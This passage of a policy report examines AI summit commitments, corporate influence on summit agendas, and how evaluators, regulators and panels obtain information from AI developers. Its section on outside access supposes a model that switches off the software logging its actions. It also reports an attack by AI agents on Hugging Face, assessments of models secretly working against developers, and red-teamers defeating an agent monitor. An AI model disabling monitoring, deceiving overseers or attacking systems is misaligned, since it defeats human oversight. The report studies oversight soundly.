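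Whether this broke the Seoul commitments is debatable. The promise in them not to deploy has no exception for a company with reckless competitors. But the clause that lets companies change their approach covers all eight numbered paragraphs, including that promise. Read literally, it allows a company to revise even the most important part of the agreement as long as it explains why, which Anthropic did.

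The episode also shows a weakness in asking companies to make such promises individually. Anthropic argues that a company gives up too much by holding back unless others do the same. A summit is a natural place to solve that problem because the competitors are all there, but the Seoul commitments did not make any company's promise depend on the others keeping theirs.

### The 793 events in New Delhi

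India made its summit far more open than the earlier ones. It set up seven working groups, on subjects such as science, jobs and skills, and "safe and trusted AI", and published their results. The government publicly invited organisations anywhere in the world to host official events beforehand, and Bansal reported close to 500 such events in six months. Civil society groups also ran accredited sessions within the summit. Hickok and colleagues, who held a side event for over 400 people, credit India with creating new openings for researchers and campaigners from developing countries.

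Companies still had much more of the programme than campaigners did. *India's 'AI Impact Summit' Promises Little More Than Spectacle* (Gupta, 2026) analysed 793 public events. National and state government bodies helped organise about 40% of them, and companies and industry associations accounted for another 35%. That leaves about 25% for everyone else, including universities and civil society groups without close ties to the government.

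Gupta, who directs a digital rights group, concluded that the government and large technology companies held the power to set the agenda. The figures support this more strongly for the government than for the companies, because the government ran the summit and the largest share of events. Industry's 35% share includes start-ups and chambers of commerce as well as the largest developers, and these groups do not all want the same things. The analysis came out the day before the summit opened, so it covers what organisers had planned.

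A count of events gives a start-up's demonstration the same weight as a meeting of national leaders. Gupta's analysis of two prominent events, a roundtable for chief executives and a leaders' plenary, is more telling. The programme had no comparable event for trade unions, human rights groups or marginalised communities. Gupta also found few words such as "accountability" or "discrimination" in the titles of the main sessions, but called this a rough analysis.

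The division was clearest on 19 February, the fourth day, when Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke to heads of state and senior executives. Hickok and colleagues report that the organisers did not let civil society attend that day. Events with many heads of state usually have strict security limits on entry, which might explain some of this, but not why the organisers admitted chief executives but not civil society. The best-known photograph of the summit shows Modi holding hands with a row of mostly American technology executives.

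Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, praised India for holding the first summit that was not invitation-only but criticised this exclusion. She was speaking on what Alanoca and Okolo describe as the summit's only all-women panel, in a distant room in the last session of the last day. The summit's dates also overlapped with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan, which probably kept some people away.

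The working groups had less effect on the outcome than their number suggests. The group on safe and trusted AI proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a shared collection of tools for testing AI in developing countries, but the declaration did not contain the word "safety". Hickok and colleagues found little connection between what academics and civil society discussed and what governments decided.

### What companies promised in New Delhi

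Thirteen developers, including Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* also lists Indian developers such as Sarvam and BharatGen. The signatories agreed to publish anonymous, combined data about how people use their systems, and to improve testing in languages and cultures that developers have neglected.

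Both promises could be useful. A labour ministry could use the data to see which jobs are changing. Better testing in Hindi or Swahili could reveal dangerous medical advice that tests in English would miss. But these promises require little of companies. Each company decides which data to publish, and a model that works well in more languages is easier to sell.

The commitments contain nothing like the Seoul promise to hold back a dangerous model. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, said that people discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but that none of these topics made it into the official outcome. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) also quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who thought it "a good sign" that companies had made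 any commitments and said he hoped they would lead to binding agreements.

### Sponsors and investors

There is little public information about who paid for the summits, much less than ICANN and the IGF publish about their income. Gupta reported that chambers of commerce were both sponsors and "intellectual architects" of the New Delhi event, but gave no amounts. ORF, the think tank that published *Countdown to the India AI Impact Summit 2026*, lists the Reliance Foundation, the charitable arm of the conglomerate Reliance Industries, as a partner in two events in New York in September 2025. A partner might supply money, a venue or speakers. None of this shows that a sponsor influenced the declaration.

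Investment probably gave companies more leverage than sponsorship did. India's electronics minister said the country expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology over two years. That figure is hard to reconcile with the individual pledges because the two largest cover longer periods. Reliance pledged $110 billion over seven years, and Adani, another Indian conglomerate, pledged $100 billion by 2035. Some of the money was also not new, since Google had announced its $15 billion for Indian data centres the year before.

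Even so, these sums far exceed the cost of a conference. They came mainly from Indian conglomerates, which build data centres and do not compete with OpenAI or Google to train the most capable models. A host that wants this money has a reason to keep the summit friendly, whether or not anyone asks it to.

### Complaints about AI for Good

Critics have made similar complaints about AI for Good, an annual event in Geneva that the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecoms agency, runs separately from the AI summits. Alanoca and Okolo write that almost half of the speakers in 2025 came from technology companies, and that the event censored Abeba Birhane on subjects such as AI's effects on society. They call this corporate capture. Birhane is a prominent critic of the industry and one of the researchers who catalogued mechanisms of capture in news reports.

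The share of speakers is weak evidence for that, since an event about uses of AI will attract the people who build it. Censoring a critic would be more serious, because it would mean the organisers had controlled what the audience heard. But Alanoca and Okolo give no details and do not claim that a company asked for it. An agency might silence a speaker to please a sponsor, to avoid offending a government, or out of its own caution, and only the first would involve the industry. The complaint matters for the summits mainly because they move to Geneva in 2027.

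### Why safety gave way to investment

Critics of the summits most often suggest company pressure as the explanation. Companies had an obvious motive to prefer a trade event, where they could find customers, to a safety summit, which may lead to rules. They also had leverage. The AI Now Institute observes that the chief executives who attend the summits ignore other international meetings on AI, so a host that wants them there has to offer something they like.

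There is no evidence that companies used this leverage to change the agenda. Nobody has published a draft declaration with a company's comments on it, or identified an executive who threatened to stay away unless the host dropped safety. For the EU's code, by contrast, campaigners found papers in which Google and Microsoft asked for the change they later got. Not all companies were hostile to safety as a subject, either. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had safety frameworks before the Seoul summit, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), and the commitments drew on them.

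The hosts' ambitions explain more. Sinha (2026), in *India's AI Summit Could Prove to be New Delhi's Lost Opportunity*, argues that France and India both treated the summits mainly as trade events for attracting investment. This fits the record closely, since the theme changed with each host. President Emmanuel Macron used the Paris summit to promote French AI companies. India had recently offered cloud companies a long tax holiday. According to one researcher Bansal interviewed, it had also halved the budget of its national AI programme, which increased its need for private money.

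India also had reasons unrelated to pleasing companies. A country where many people lack doctors may care more about whether AI can help diagnose disease than about whether a future model will escape human control. Dhruv Garg, of an Indian policy research group that organised events for the summit, told Bansal that the early summits had established guardrails and that governments could now focus on using AI. His argument is less convincing because the guardrails were unfinished. When India hosted the summit, eight of the 20 Seoul signatories had still not published a full framework.

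American policy is the third possible cause. In Paris, the US vice president attacked excessive regulation and the United States refused to endorse the statement. In New Delhi, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, rejected centralised oversight of AI and encouraged countries to build on American technology. A host that wanted the United States to sign therefore had good reason to avoid language about global rules. India's declaration did not mention safety, and the United States signed it.

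The timing suggests that American policy reinforced a change that had already begun. Freshfields' summary of the Seoul summit, *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, already called the next one the "AI Action Summit". The name had lost the word "safety" well before the new American administration took office in January 2025. Britain refused to endorse the Paris text partly because it did too little about national security, then endorsed the New Delhi text anyway, which American pressure alone does not easily explain.

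The hosts' ambitions are the best-supported explanation for the new agenda, and American policy probably did more to shape the wording in New Delhi. The three causes are hard to separate completely, because the American government wanted other countries to buy American AI, the companies wanted to sell it, and India wanted the companies to invest. Since these interests aligned, companies may have got much of what they wanted without having to ask.

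That would not count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's test, but it would still be a form of dependence. A government competing for data centres is in a weak position to demand that the companies that build them accept costly safety rules, and it may not notice how much its priorities have changed.

Companies also disagreed about what the summits should promote. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, warned in a speech in New Delhi against relying on foreign suppliers who could switch off a country's AI. American companies, meanwhile, were offering to supply "sovereign" AI. Each position suited the company that took it, and the industry had no shared view that could have controlled the agenda.

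### What governments gained from having companies there

The best argument for inviting companies is that only they can open unreleased models to outsiders. At Bletchley, four major developers agreed to let governments test their systems before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had not yet given Britain's testing institute the agreed access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). By August 2025, at least Google was describing the institute's tests as a normal part of developing its models.

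Companies might have given some access without a summit, since several were already working with outside testers. But a public promise gave officials and journalists something specific to ask about. Politico could not have reported that three companies were late if they had not agreed to something, and the parliamentarians who wrote to Google could quote a numbered paragraph.

The Seoul commitments also led nine companies that had no published framework to publish one. However vague they are, these frameworks let researchers compare companies and notice when one weakens its policy. A summit without companies could not have obtained them, although it could have issued a stronger declaration.

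The AI Now Institute objects that voluntary promises can create an illusion of progress while companies carry on as usual. This is a real danger, as the weak frameworks show. But the promises also made legislation easier, because lawmakers could point to companies that were already writing frameworks, which made it harder to claim that the task was impossible. California now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of it, as Stelling and colleagues explain. The EU's code of practice also requires companies that sign it to give regulators a framework.

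But a company that can be fined for breaking its own framework has a reason to keep it vague. A regulator can check whether a company kept a promise to pause at a precise threshold, but a company can hardly break a promise to "consider" pausing "as appropriate". The law has therefore made the wording of these documents more important, and companies still write most of it.

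## Getting technical knowledge from developers without giving them control

To tell whether a company follows its own safety framework, outsiders need some of its private information, including what its unreleased models can do and what has gone wrong internally. It is hard to get this information without letting the company decide what everyone concludes from it.

Suppose a developer finishes training a model in March and plans to release it in September. In April, its engineers notice that the model, while working on the company's own code, sometimes switches off the software that records its actions. They retrain it and the problem seems to go away. Whether anyone outside the company learns about this depends on how outsiders get their information.

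### Scientific panels

The International AI Safety Report grew out of the Bletchley summit. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and about 100 experts contribute. Some 30 governments, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominate members of an advisory panel, but the writers decide what the report says. Companies and civil society groups can comment on drafts. This is a sensible way to use companies' knowledge, because their engineers can point out mistakes about how training works without controlling the text.

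The UN General Assembly created a second body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or affiliation, so no company can have more than two employees on the panel. This limit does not cover a professor whose laboratory relies on a company's money or computers, so the disclosure rule matters too. The General Assembly appointed the first members in February 2026 over the objection of the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

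These rules do more to protect the panels' judgment than to protect the evidence it is based on. Both panels mainly assess existing research, and neither can make a company hand anything over. If the developer in the example publishes nothing about what happened in April, the panels will probably never find out, however independent their members are.

### Testing by government institutes

Government testers can examine a model before its public release. Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, do this under voluntary agreements with developers. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had worked with both institutes and had given outside assessors early versions of its o3 model as well as the final release candidates. Early versions are useful because a tester who sees only the finished model can't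 tell whether an unwanted behavior appeared during training and later became harder to detect.

The institutes also know things that companies don't, so on some subjects each depends on the other's knowledge. Anthropic has described governments' expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling as a unique contribution. Officials who have seen what real attackers try may be better judges of a hacking test than the engineers who built the model.

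The public learns much less than the institutes do. OpenAI told the survey that it reported outside assessors' findings in its own safety documents "where possible and relevant". So the company often writes the account that most people read. In the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro, outsiders could not establish whether the British institute had tested the model before its release.

A voluntary agreement also limits what the institutes can look for. They might find the problem with the recording software if the company gave them the March version and let them test it with the same tools its engineers used. They would probably miss it if they got only the retrained model in August and spent two weeks asking it about biological weapons. The company decides which version and tools they get, and it may give less access next time to an institute that complains too loudly.

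### Reporting required by law

A law can make reporting mandatory. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to demand documents, test models itself or through independent experts it appoints, and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

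California's frontier AI law, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. These summaries are important because they cover models that the public has never seen.

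Much still depends on the company in this example. California's definition of a critical safety incident includes a model using deceptive techniques to get round its developer's controls or monitoring, but only if the behaviour occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. The company's lawyers could decide that the model was careless rather than deceptive, or that the risk was small, and report nothing. The law protects some employees who disclose serious dangers, so an engineer who disagreed could still go to the authorities.

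Neither law is designed mainly to inform the public. California exempts these reports from its public records law and plans to publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. The EU requires officials to protect trade secrets. Companies in California may also remove trade secrets and security details from the documents they have to publish. They must describe what they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years, so an investigator can later check whether the reason was genuine.

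Regulators also need people who can understand the technical information they receive. METR, the non-profit that keeps the list of companies' safety frameworks, earns a small part of its income helping the European AI Office work out how to assess the risk of losing control of AI. It also receives money from Britain's AI Security Institute. Governments may therefore hear from the same small group of experts that companies invite into their offices.

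### Putting outsiders inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who has much the same access to an AI company as its staff. The idea became prominent in September 2026, after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine its training as well as its finished models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, soon made a similar promise.

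Outsiders had already reviewed companies' private evidence, mostly from a distance. Anthropic gave METR internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees for a 2025 review of one of the company's risk reports. In early 2026, several companies let METR study their most capable internal models and the unedited text of the models' reasoning. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then approved which non-public information it could disclose.

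This approach is weak because the reviewer has to know what to ask for. If nobody mentions the problem with the recording software, a reviewer is unlikely to request the file on it. Someone who works in the building for months might hear about the problem from an engineer or come across it in the company's records.

### METR's terms at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that it had begun giving METR this kind of access. Six METR employees had Anthropic equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They could use roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors, and Anthropic encouraged its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on similar risks.

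METR decides what to conclude and publishes its own reports, which Anthropic cannot veto. Anthropic can require redactions only in categories set in advance. Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, lists examples such as customers' data, legally privileged material and information about model design. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

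Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish. They include SecureBio, which works on biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. A reader needs to know which evaluator wrote a report and on what terms, since "independent evaluation" could describe any of these arrangements.

### What METR has published about Anthropic

The most important report so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. It assesses how much AI is speeding up AI development. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for 11 weeks. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and employees' use of AI.

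METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main measurement was a score that combines many tests:

| Way of calculating the speed-up | Result |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
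| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR also guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, but considered this very uncertain. It said it would not be surprised if the true speed-up was closer to 1.3 or 3 times. An outsider could not have produced this study from public information.

Readers can't check most of it, though. Anthropic redacted what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", including estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts and details of what was slowing the company down. METR was allowed to describe the kinds of evidence it had seen, so readers at least know what kinds are missing.

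Anthropic's promise of narrow redactions did not apply to this study, which began on 12 August, two months before the company announced its new terms. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the report, so it is too early to tell how the narrower categories will work. They may limit redactions less than they seem to if Anthropic interprets "the design of models" broadly.

Anthropic said that the redactions removed information that could speed up other developers. This is a good reason to keep some of it out of a public report, since competitors could learn from a study of what makes AI research faster. It is a weaker reason for refusing to show the evidence to anyone else. A parliamentary committee, for example, might leak the information but would not use it to train a rival model. In late November, the chair of a British parliamentary committee asked about the redactions.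 Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), replied on 4 December that the company could not provide the unredacted report, and acknowledged that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic withdrew this part of the study midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion. In some ways this is more worrying than a redaction, because the evaluator still knows the answer after a redaction, while here nobody outside the company knows it.

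Even so, METR has disagreed with its host. In May 2026, it reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risks from automated research were low and found that the company's report did not adequately support that conclusion (METR, 2026). One problem was a staff survey with too few participants and loosely worded questions. METR says Anthropic then shared more evidence for an updated review, including an internal critique of the report and the full list of survey questions.

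Another disagreement concerned Anthropic's risk report of August 2026. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

METR read both the public and the private versions of that report. In public, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and described a higher true figure as plausible. Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

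The public statement may have been accurate, but it was more reassuring than the private one. A government institute that tested only the model, or a scientist who read only the public report, would have missed the difference. This is probably the best evidence so far that embedded evaluators can limit a company's control over information.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November 2026, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a specific assignment:

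| Assessor | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Bad behaviour that OpenAI may have missed during its largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training based on rewards | Sets its own priorities within that run; a separate study of OpenAI's monitoring should follow |
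| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception | Six weeks, starting in early December |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly advises OpenAI's researchers, but will publish some findings |

OpenAI has not promised these groups the access that METR has at Anthropic. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can use a handful of models, including at least one for internal use only, and can read selected tests, safety documents and many records of earlier training. It can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

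OpenAI can ask any of the assessors to redact confidential information or delay publication. Apollo Research's terms, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), let OpenAI request redactions even of the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to explain these limits publicly an essential part of the agreement.

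Apollo also can't publish what OpenAI employees say in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent proof. For example, if an engineer mentions over lunch that a monitoring system was down for a week, Apollo could look for a gap in the system's records. If OpenAI refuses to confirm the claim, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings. The rule is reasonable in that the engineer might be wrong, but it also gives OpenAI some control over the kind of information Apollo is supposed to get by being on site.

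Transluce faces a stricter limit, because it may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. If it discovered something like the April problem in such a model, the public would not learn about it from Transluce's report. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report. This is a useful protection against managers who want to ignore bad news, but the committee is still part of OpenAI's governance.

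The program disappointed many safety researchers. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read Slack, where OpenAI's staff discuss their work. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve the company before having a substantive conversation, which may deter employees who want to report a problem quietly.

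OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors could ask to speak to more employees. Mowshowitz praised the choice of assessors and the value of their assignments but concluded that the program did not fulfil Altman's promise. This seems right, since Apollo's project could show whether OpenAI's models try to evade monitoring, a very important question, even if Apollo can't freely search the company for other such questions.

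None of the four has published a report under these agreements yet, but an earlier exercise gives some idea of what they could achieve. On 22 October, METR published the results of a three-week study in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety group, tried to defeat the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. They found several new weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates*. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this.

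### Who pays, and who can send the evaluators home

METR is funded by donations. It takes no money from AI companies or from employees of frontier developers, although it uses large amounts of free computing credit from the companies. In August 2026 it reported about $71 million in new funding commitments over the previous six months. Transluce accepts only computing, equipment and office space from OpenAI for its project. A developer could therefore end either group's access without putting it out of business.

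Goodfire's position is less clear. Mowshowitz thought its assignment looked a lot like contract work, and cited a report in *The Information* that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had refused. Turning down so much money is a sign of independence, but a firm whose main audience is OpenAI's researchers has a different job from one that reports to the public. Counting both as the same kind of outside check would be misleading.

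Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic to be independent. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI companies' employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated someone at the company under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

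METR's critical reviews are good evidence that it doesn't simply agree with Anthropic, but they don't remove conflicts of interest. During the November study, one member of METR's team had been discussing a job at Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. Consultants described the same problem at ICANN, where people assess companies that might later hire them. OpenAI's protocol for its assessors includes conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which should help. But strict rules could exclude qualified assessors, because few people understand these systems well and many of them have friends or former colleagues at the companies.

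METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which officials work inside the largest banks. The comparison is helpful but incomplete, because Anthropic let METR in voluntarily, while the law prevents a bank from removing examiners whose conclusions it dislikes. On the other hand, METR publishes many of its findings, while bank examiners normally keep theirs confidential.

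Ending the arrangement would at least be embarrassing. Anthropic and OpenAI have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. But a company could keep that pledge and still replace a difficult evaluator with an easier one.

The companies' fear of leaks also hinders wider access. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved may know about a company's unreleased models, which they discuss under code names. These precautions make companies more willing to share, but they also mean that fewer colleagues can check the work, so the public has to trust very few people.

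### Sharing between competitors

A warning about a model can be useful to other developers long before it is safe to publish. If one company learns that a model can switch off its monitoring, others may want to check their own models right away. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to work together on safety, and Amazon and Meta joined later. In 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information about weaknesses in models, threats from attackers and dangerous capabilities.

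The recipients of such a warning are the people best able to act on it, but no member has a duty to tell the public. The members choose what to share and publish, and all have an interest in avoiding an industry scandal. The forum can help companies fix problems, but outsiders can't tell from it whether they have.

Competitors can also test each other's models. OpenAI and Anthropic did this in 2025, and Anthropic argued that no single team could explore every useful test, as VentureBeat reported. A rival has the skill to find problems and a motive to look hard for them. It also has a motive to make the other company look bad, and each side may test the other leniently if it expects leniency in return.

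The more companies coordinate, the more they risk violating antitrust law, which forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict competition. In September 2026, Amodei called for the industry to slow down and asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks. Altman thought safety work did not have to wait for a waiver. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

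Under antitrust law, sharing a warning is very different from agreeing to delay a product. American antitrust authorities said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break the law, because it differs from sharing prices or business plans. A notice that a certain trick defeats a model's safeguards is similar to that kind of information. A promise by four companies not to release a better model until next year is much closer to what antitrust law is meant to prevent, because customers would lose the benefit of competition even if the companies had good motives.

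A broad antitrust exemption could therefore protect a cartel as well as a safety agreement. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The Chamber represents businesses and the respondents were not a random sample, but guidance does seem enough to let companies share warnings. Companies that want to slow AI development together face a harder legal problem.

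Amodei's pledge presented embedded evaluators as the main way to verify promises about the pace of development. An evaluator could confirm that each company was keeping such a promise without passing one company's training methods to another. This would reduce the exchange of sensitive information between rivals, but an illegal agreement between them would still be illegal.

### How the channels compare

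The people with the deepest access mostly depend on the company's permission, and those who are freest to publish usually see the least. Legal reporting is a partial exception because regulators can demand information, but they keep much of it confidential.

| Channel | Depth of access | Independence from developers | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panels | Mostly published research | High; governments nominate or appoint experts, who have limits on conflicts | Writers control the text |
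| Government institutes | Unreleased models, if the company agrees | Public funding, but voluntary access | Varies by agreement; companies often summarise the results |
| Reports required by law | Incidents and risk summaries; the EU can also demand documents and test models | Companies write the reports; regulators can investigate | Regulators publish little |
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools, documents and staff | No company funding, but Anthropic can end access | No company veto; narrow redactions under the October terms |
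| OpenAI's four assessors | Selected models, records and, for some, staff | Varies; OpenAI sets the limits of access | OpenAI can request redactions and delays; Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Frontier Model Forum | Whatever members choose to share | None; the members are developers | Members decide |

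## Which lessons carry over, and what rules a summit could adopt

Developers now set most of the terms on which outsiders examine their models. Governments could use a summit to ask for better terms, since the leading companies are all there. They would probably get more of what they ask for if those companies had less say over the agenda and the wording. ICANN and the IGF have dealt with similar problems for 20 years or more, but a summit can't simply copy their rules because it has much less power than ICANN and is less permanent than either.

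### How far the comparison with ICANN holds

The Internet Governance Project's 2024 critique of multistakeholder ideas suggested asking what a body governs, how it gets leverage over people's behaviour, and whom it represents. Its examples were RIPE and APNIC, which hand out internet addresses in and around Europe and in the Asia-Pacific region. Each keeps a register of who holds which addresses. Other networks will not send traffic to a company missing from the register, so companies have a strong reason to follow the rules.

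ICANN's control of the root zone helps it enforce its rules, but an AI summit has no comparable power. A developer can ignore a summit's declaration and still keep its chips, data and customers. A summit's scope is also unclear, since it could cover anything from computer chips to hiring software.

Mark Datysgeld, commenting on CircleID's *Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance*, argued that internet governance could be captured because everybody needs the single root. Someone who dislikes the rules for one AI model can download another, retrain it and run it independently. He doubted that any chokepoint in AI, such as the supply of computing power, would ever be as hard to avoid.

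This is convincing for open models that people have already downloaded, but less so for frontier developers, which need enormous numbers of advanced chips. Governments also have some control over who can use the best models. The programme for a Swiss conference, C4DT's *AI Sovereignty* (2026), describes American export controls on frontier models as a shock to countries that depended on those models. But this leverage comes from governments' own laws, so a summit can use it only if those governments agree.

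The summits also lack continuity, because they have no secretariat and the host keeps changing. Hickok and colleagues point out that Switzerland became the confirmed host for 2027 only at the New Delhi summit, 16 months before its own summit. Swiss officials had already been in touch with the Indian organisers, according to an internal paper from BAKOM (2026), the Swiss communications office. Such contacts help, but they do not oblige a new host to follow up on what companies promised the previous host.

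### The exchange between Mok and Bekele

In early 2026, several people with long experience of internet governance argued on CircleID, a website for the internet industry, about whether AI governance should draw on ICANN at all. Chris McElroy started the discussion with a list of questions, including whether "multi-stakeholder" was a buzzword that hid capture by companies or states.

Charles Mok, a Stanford researcher who has held several roles at ICANN, replied in CircleID's *Do We Need Alignment Between Internet Governance and AI Governance?* that internet governance had benefited from unusual luck. The American government wanted to hand over managing domain names, and capable engineers were ready to design a system for it. Each name also had to be unique, so registries could charge for them and ICANN could collect a steady income, which helped pay for open participation. People wanted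 a single internet, whereas most governments want a choice of AI systems.

Mok had not come across the view that the word "multi-stakeholder" hid capture, and did not accept that ICANN's accountability was merely "performative". Mok thought AI governance was much worse, having started with heavy corporate capture and left no room for civil society. Mok described the summits as government roadshows for attracting investment.

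Sophia Bekele disagreed in CircleID's *The IRP Docket Speaks Louder Than Theory*. Bekele's company had applied to run .africa and won an Independent Review Process (IRP) against ICANN, but a procedural rule later kept its evidence from going to trial. Bekele cited several other cases as signs of the same problem:

- The applicant for .inc, .llc and .llp won its case and $235,000 in fees, but ICANN still denied the applications.
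- The .persiangulf case lasted 11 years. It ended in January 2026 because the company that brought it had not legally existed since 2018.
- Namecheap won its claims about transparency, but the contracts in dispute stayed as they were.

Bekele wanted any new AI body to be able to examine staff conduct as well as board decisions, and to guard against procedural traps. Bekele also wanted it to preserve evidence of misconduct even if a court cannot act on it, and to let developing countries help write the rules.

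Mok and Bekele disagreed less than it seemed. Mok replied in a comment that ICANN could not be a model for AI, and that the point had been to make AI governance more multistakeholder. Bekele then quoted a 2024 post in which Mok had called ICANN a "potential model", but accepted the clarification.

Bekele's cases are good evidence that a claimant can win against ICANN and get very little, but weaker evidence of corporate capture. The main complaint about .africa is that ICANN helped the African Union oppose the application through the governments' committee, which would be influence by states rather than corporations. The .persiangulf case mostly shows that nobody checked whether the claimant still existed. A list of disputes also leaves out the decisions that nobody thought worth challenging, and Bekele, as one of the claimants, is not a neutral judge of the disputes.

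The summits compare worse with ICANN than either writer suggests. Bekele could at least cite ICANN's bylaws, a ruling and a public file, while a campaigner whose proposal disappears from a summit declaration has no equivalent to cite.

### Which lessons survive

Anything that relies on ICANN's contracts does not carry over. A summit can't charge developers a fee for each model or block the sale of a company, and it has no bylaws that someone could accuse it of breaking.

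The lessons about participation carry over much better. People whose employers pay for their time can outlast volunteers in any long process, and outsiders need to know who is paying for an argument. The first problem still applies to a summit that lasts only a few days, because officials do most of the work in the months before, and flying to Geneva costs a small charity more than joining a conference call.

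The disputes over .org also suggest acting early, since stopping the sale was much easier than undoing the contracts. Governments are unlikely to reopen a declaration that dozens of them have endorsed, so a summit's rules have to apply while the declaration is being drafted.

### The São Paulo guidelines

The São Paulo guidelines already set out general principles for multistakeholder processes. They came out of NETmundial+10, a conference that Brazil's internet steering committee hosted in April 2024. Under the guidelines, organisers should take account of unequal power between participants, and be open and accountable at every stage from defining the problem to reviewing the results.

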